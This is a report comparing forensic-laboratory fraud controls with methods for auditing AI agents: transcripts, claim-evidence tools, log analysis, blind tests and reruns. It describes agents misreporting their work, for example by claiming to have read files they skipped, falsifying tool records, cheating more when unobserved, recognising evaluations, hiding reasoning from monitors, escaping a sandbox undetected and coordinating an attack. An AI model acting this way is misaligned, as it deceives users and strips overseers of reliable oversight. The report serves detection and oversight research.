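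The Center's Quality Division once submitted what it believed was cocaine, and the analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine. Further tests showed that the analyst was right and that the Quality Division had most likely contaminated the sample while preparing it. Someone guessing from the look of the powder would have had no reason to mention methamphetamine, so the answer was strong evidence that the analyst had tested the sample.

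## How far the laboratory controls carry over to AI agents

Houston's blind tests have not yet exposed an analyst who invents results, so cases where someone was caught are a better guide to which controls work. The table compares ten laboratories where staff invented results or falsified closely related records. It leaves out unproven allegations, such as the one about 380,000 negative results in Hillside, Illinois.

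| Laboratory | What staff faked | What exposed it | Time until exposure | Checks that had missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Bio-Test | Animal weights, blood tests and deaths | FDA inspectors compared a report with the laboratory's records | About 5 years for the naproxen study | The client's visits and review, the FDA's reading of the report |
| Able Laboratories | Passing results for drugs that had failed | FDA inspectors opened the electronic records | Unknown | Earlier FDA inspections |
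| Cetero Research | Who did the work, and when | Records named technicians who were not in the building | Up to 6 years | Unknown |
| FBI DNA unit | Negative controls | A colleague happened to glance at a screen | 26 months | Open proficiency tests, case reviews, audits, accreditation |
| Hinton laboratory, Massachusetts | Drug tests | Colleagues spoke to the State Police | 3 to 4 years, by Dookhan's account | A paper audit, announced retests |
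| Colorado Bureau of Investigation | Missing or low DNA quantities | An intern reported an anomaly | About 15 years | Reviews of single cases, an internal review in 2018 |
| Maryland General Hospital | Acceptable readings for failed controls | A former technician wrote to health officials | 19 months | Accreditation, the state's response to an earlier complaint |
| LabElite | Negative COVID-19 results | Not public | 11 months until the FBI's search | An inspection of another of its sites |
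| Houston police laboratory | Four drug results | Supervisors' technical reviews | Before anyone used the results in court | None known |
| Atlas Bioscience | Clean results for supplements | Journalists sent contaminated samples | Unknown | Unknown |

Colleagues who reported their suspicions exposed three of the ten cases: Hinton, Colorado and Maryland General. The FBI case came out by accident. Regulators exposed three more by comparing reports with other records, two of them, Industrial Bio-Test and Able, during inspections. Technical reviews caught the Houston chemists, and a blind test caught Atlas. The evidence that exposed LabElite is not public. No open proficiency test, paper audit or accreditation visit exposed any of the ten.

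The table includes only cases that somebody found, so it omits analysts whom no control caught and those whom a good control deterred. Few laboratories used blind tests, so these had little opportunity to expose anyone, whereas colleagues were in the room every day. Long-running frauds also attract official inquiries, while a supervisor who catches a faked result within a week may only write a reprimand. The choice of cases affects the comparison too, since counting each of the 20 severe cases that Arizona's auditors found in drinking-water laboratories would put audits far ahead of colleagues.

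Even so, colleagues contributed to four of the ten discoveries, and of the laboratory controls, they have the weakest equivalent for AI agents. An agent often works alone, and its user may not know what the work should look like. The closest equivalent to a colleague is a main agent instructed to double-check its subagents. But agents can also help each other misbehave, as OpenAI's did when they coordinated their attack on Hugging Face.

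### Transcripts as raw data

Agent software usually saves a transcript automatically. In this respect, an agent's work is easier to audit than a colour test at the Hinton laboratory, which left only the chemist's note. But subagents' records may be kept outside that transcript, and Smyth and colleagues found that developers' command-line tools store them differently.

A transcript, like the FBI's instrument files, can expose a problem only if somebody reads it. It is also unreliable if the agent can alter it, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found some falsified tool records. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) recommends that developers treat the transcripts of potentially hostile agents as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display them like other critical security systems. Rein adds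 that current agents still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence.

Records that the agent did not create can provide a second check, as attendance records did at Cetero. AI providers count the tokens that a model processes. If the total for a run is smaller than the number of tokens in the files, the agent cannot have read them all. Lawler similarly tried to compare Dookhan's claimed tests with the reagents she had used. A large total is much weaker evidence that the agent read the files, because agent software typically resends earlier text to the model at every step.

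Some claims also need more evidence than one transcript can contain. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) examined 12 claims from an experiment in which agents made economic choices, and asked which kinds of evidence would settle each one. A transcript and the final outcome together settled none of them, because they lacked information such as the experiment's protocol and evidence about the whole batch of runs. A transcript can show whether an agent opened a file, but a user can't tell whether the agent reported its best result out of 20 attempts without knowing that there were 20. Similarly, an inspector at Able had to find the test runs that analysts had not printed.

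### Tools that link each claim to its evidence

A long transcript may contain everything a reviewer needs and still take hours to read. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a tool that lets the reviewer start from a claim in the final report and work backwards. It builds a map of the run in several steps:

1. Ordinary software copies the transcript and sorts it into records, such as messages, tool calls and outputs. It marks any entry it does not recognise instead of dropping it.
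2. An AI model groups the records into units of work, such as a command with its output, and identifies the files and plots involved.
3. The model groups those units into phases, such as inspecting data, making changes and validating the result.
4. The model links the pieces. A link might record that a command produced a file, that a test checked it, or that the file supports a claim.

In one trial, a coding agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then noticed a problem with missing data, fixed it and tested the fix separately. Its closing message reported one passing run, but a reviewer could use the map to see which test covered which behaviour. The map would help with partial work, where an agent runs a real check and then describes it too broadly.

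Only the first step is mechanical, and the model's groups and links may be incomplete or wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore call the map an aid to auditing and keep the original records beside it. They demonstrated the tool on two sessions but did not measure how many false claims it helps people catch.

*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) measured detection on fact-checking data rather than agents' transcripts. An AI agent compared 2,335 claims with the evidence supplied for each and sent doubtful ones back to the author. It flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims whose evidence was missing, mixed or contradictory (89%). It also flagged 295 of the 900 claims that the evidence supported (33%).

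Suppose an agent's reports contain 1,000 claims, 100 of them poorly supported. With these error rates, a reviewer would examine about 384 flagged claims instead of all 1,000, and would miss 11 of the 100 poorly supported ones. Most of the flagged claims would be sound. The rates could also be worse on transcripts, because Chen and colleagues gave their agent the relevant evidence, whereas an auditor of a transcript has to find the evidence first or establish that there isn't any.

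A program can check simple claims about actions without an AI judge. It can list the files whose text never reached the agent, as OverclaimBench's software did, and check whether the agent ran its tests after its last change to the code. The second check would have caught the agent in *AgentSWE* that claimed to have tested a final version when it hadn't. A company could run both checks on every report and use AI judges and human reviewers only for vaguer claims, such as "I reviewed the design carefully".

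### Reading logs at scale

Researchers often score an agent only on its final result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that these scores cannot be trusted unless someone also examines the logs of the agent's inputs, actions and outputs. For example, an agent may have found the answer online, or failed only because a tool was broken.

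Researchers examined 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks for faults. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones, then had AI judges read the logs and checked the judges' findings by hand. Half of the tasks were faulty. Nine had answers inconsistent with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the average rate at which agents completed a task on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

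This is good evidence that reading logs can uncover problems that don't show up in scores, but it doesn't measure how often reading them catches false reports. The faults were in the tests, and in this case the agents had done better than their scores suggested.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that an AI judge looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text has a much easier task than an agent that must act sensibly over thousands of steps. They are answering a common objection that nobody can read millions of words of logs, so an AI judge has to, and it may be as unreliable as the agent. They also recommend comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones on logs that nobody used to develop its instructions.

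The evidence on that reply is mixed. An AI reviewer caught far more faults in research papers when it had the logs and code, and OverclaimBench's judge had a list of unopened files. But Advani's AI judges, which had no such help, often accepted confident closing messages.

People can also be misled by an agent's explanation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes skimming runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong, but closer inspection showed that the model had reported numbers that differed from those in its own code. Salemi similarly accepted Dookhan's paperwork. A reviewer should therefore read the code or tool output before the agent's explanation of it.

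The purpose of an audit determines which errors matter most, so *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) makes defining the purpose its first step. A company that wants to stop false reports before they reach customers can tolerate many false alarms if someone has time to check them. But if the company wants to know whether a new model makes fewer false reports than the old one, false alarms could distort the answer as badly as missed cases. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor, even after several revisions, may miss some cases.

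Log analysis is less dependable against an agent that is trying to avoid detection. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results for the least protected sandbox. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

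An agent that skips half its files and says it read them usually doesn't try to hide the omission, and the missing reads are easy to find. But this could change. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the full report on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

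### Blind tests that the agent suspects

Blind tests are much cheaper for agents than for laboratories, which need a new physical sample each time. Once someone has made a folder of files with planted defects, a company can copy it for free and give it to an agent hundreds of times. An agent that keeps no memory between runs won't recognise the folder unless the test is in the model's training data.

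The transcript also makes each test more informative. A drug chemist can pass a blind test by guessing correctly, but if an agent does the same, the transcript shows that it didn't open the files.

The difficulty is that models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

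By comparison, Houston's analysts recognised about one blind case for every 18 they completed. But a model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily recognised a test. If it also considers this in 96% of its real work, doing so cannot help it tell tests from real work, and its behaviour in tests could still be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. A developer would need to measure how often the model suspects a test in both settings. A large difference between the two rates would be more worrying than a high rate in tests.

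What the model thinks the test is for also matters. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, whereas an analyst who knew they were being tested would be expected to do better. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. A false description of the test's purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

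peralice found a large effect from a single added sentence. In one task designed to tempt agents into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It does not necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the sentence revealed roughly what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a test.

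In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, as cheema notes. Fable 5.2's results in that task suggest that training has not yet produced this consistency.

Studying real sessions, as Zhang did, avoids this problem because the agent has no artificial scenario to recognise, but nobody knows in advance which defects it should find. A company could combine the two methods by planting a defect in real work, much as chemists add a surrogate compound to a customer's sample. If an agent skips 40% of the files at random, it has a 40% chance of skipping a file with a planted defect, and a 92% chance of skipping at least one of five such files.

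An agent that leaves a planted defect out of its report hasn't necessarily skipped the file, since agents sometimes read a defect without noticing it. The transcript could show whether the agent opened the file. Someone also has to remove the planted defects afterwards. A forgotten one could do more harm than the false report it was meant to expose, so a company should plant them only in a copy of the files.

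### Running the check again

Forensic laboratories sometimes get only one chance to test a sample, as when Blake's work used up the DNA. Testing does not use up software files, and a company can rerun a program's tests for little more than the cost of computer time. If its own system runs them after the agent finishes, the company does not need to rely on the agent's claim that they passed.

Rerunning a test shows whether the reported result is correct now, but not whether the agent ran the test earlier. Massachusetts had the same limitation when it retested drug samples. Rerunning the tests may be enough for a customer who only wants working software, but the company must also keep its own copy of them in case the agent deletes one that fails.

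Other work is harder to repeat. A second review of 240 proofs takes as much work as the first, and the second agent may skip the same files. A search can give different results the next day because websites have changed, and a language model may answer the same request differently. *ClaimReceipt* replayed all 600 records from the rule-based part of its experiment and got exact matches. For the 792 records from the parts that involved a language model, it kept the model's original text and replayed the steps that followed from it, without trying to generate the text again.

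A partial rerun is often a sensible compromise. A user could choose ten files at random and ask a fresh agent to review each one separately. This would take far less work than repeating the whole review, and the agent would have less to skip in each short task.

### No career to lose, and millions of runs

Laboratory controls work partly by deterrence. An analyst caught drylabbing may lose a career or go to prison, so even occasional audits can deter others. An AI agent has no career to lose, and the threat of a later audit does not deter it because its run will have ended by then. Making an agent sign its report therefore adds little. The company that uses the agent can still make a named person responsible for the report, as Good Laboratory Practice does with study directors, which gives that person a reason to check the transcript.

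An agent may still behave differently when it believes someone is watching. Fable 5.2's drop in cheating is one example, and 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when they knew about a monitor. Announcing an audit could therefore make an agent more honest or harder to audit. A company should test which happens before adding such a warning to its prompts.

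The scale is also different. Dookhan worked on an estimated 40,000 cases over her career, and Massachusetts could identify them by her name. A widely used model may do millions of jobs in a month for unconnected customers. At the SWE-chat rate of 1.8%, a million coding sessions would include about 18,000 with severe overselling. Zhang makes the same point about scale, noting that agents write a large and growing share of software.

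Auditors need fewer tests for an AI model than for a team of analysts, though, because every run uses the same model. To show that each of ten analysts has an error rate below 1%, a laboratory needs about 300 perfect results from each, or 3,000 in all. For a model, 300 perfect results can support the same conclusion about all its runs on similar work. The conclusion doesn't extend to longer jobs, different instructions or new versions of the model. GPT-5.2, for example, gave false reports about missing images far more often than GPT-5.1 did.

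Developers can also correct every copy of a model at once. Houston's police could suspend Patel for three days, but they could not change all their chemists' habits at once. OpenAI's training on impossible tasks came closer to doing that for its models, though the improvement did not last in every later version. A model trained against the same auditor used to measure its honesty may learn to trick that auditor, as OpenAI warned about graders. Keeping some audits out of training is safer, just as laboratories keep the answers to proficiency tests from their analysts.

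An AI auditor may share the faults of the agent it audits. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI companies often use their own models to monitor their internal agents. If training has taught a model to accept confident summaries, a monitor built from it may accept them too. Using another company's model should help, but Schwartz found that Claude, GPT and Gemini could all miss the same terms in a calculation. Checks by ordinary software don't have this weakness, although they may have bugs.

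monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test claims such as whether monitors cover every internal use and whether they would detect a rogue agent. Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn leads, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. This resembles a quality assurance unit under Good Laboratory Practice, except that the evaluators would not work for the company they were checking. They would still depend on the company for access, much as the FDA depended on Industrial Bio-Test for a list of its studies before it had the power to demand one.

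### Whether the comparison misleads

A critic could reject the whole comparison because drylabbing is intentional fraud, while an agent's overclaim may not be intentional. On this view, the agent is a defective product, like an instrument that displays "passed" even when it is empty. A laboratory would repair that instrument or return it to the manufacturer, but a company that thinks of its agent as a dishonest employee may instead look for motives and try warnings or punishments.

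The critic is right about blame and about controls that rely on fear, but comparing a report with its raw data does not depend on motive. The FDA's comparison at Industrial Bio-Test exposed both invented weights and rats that staff had put back in the wrong cages. The primer peaks would have been missing from Blake's control data even if she had only forgotten to load the controls.

The broken instrument is also an imperfect comparison for an AI agent. A known sample would quickly expose an instrument that always displays "passed", but an agent may do a short job properly and skip most of a long one, then write a report with plausible file counts and a description of its method. Makers of faulty instruments rarely produce convincing paperwork for work that nobody did, but laboratories have dealt with it for decades.

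A higher failure rate makes audits more productive, though the critic could cite it as another reason to doubt that laboratory controls carry over to agents. Those controls look for a few dishonest people among many honest ones, whereas agents left files unopened in two thirds of OverclaimBench's runs. Salemi's 61 retests in 2009 had perhaps an 11% chance of finding one of Dookhan's errors. An auditor who read the transcripts of five randomly chosen OverclaimBench runs would have a more than 99% chance of finding an incomplete review.
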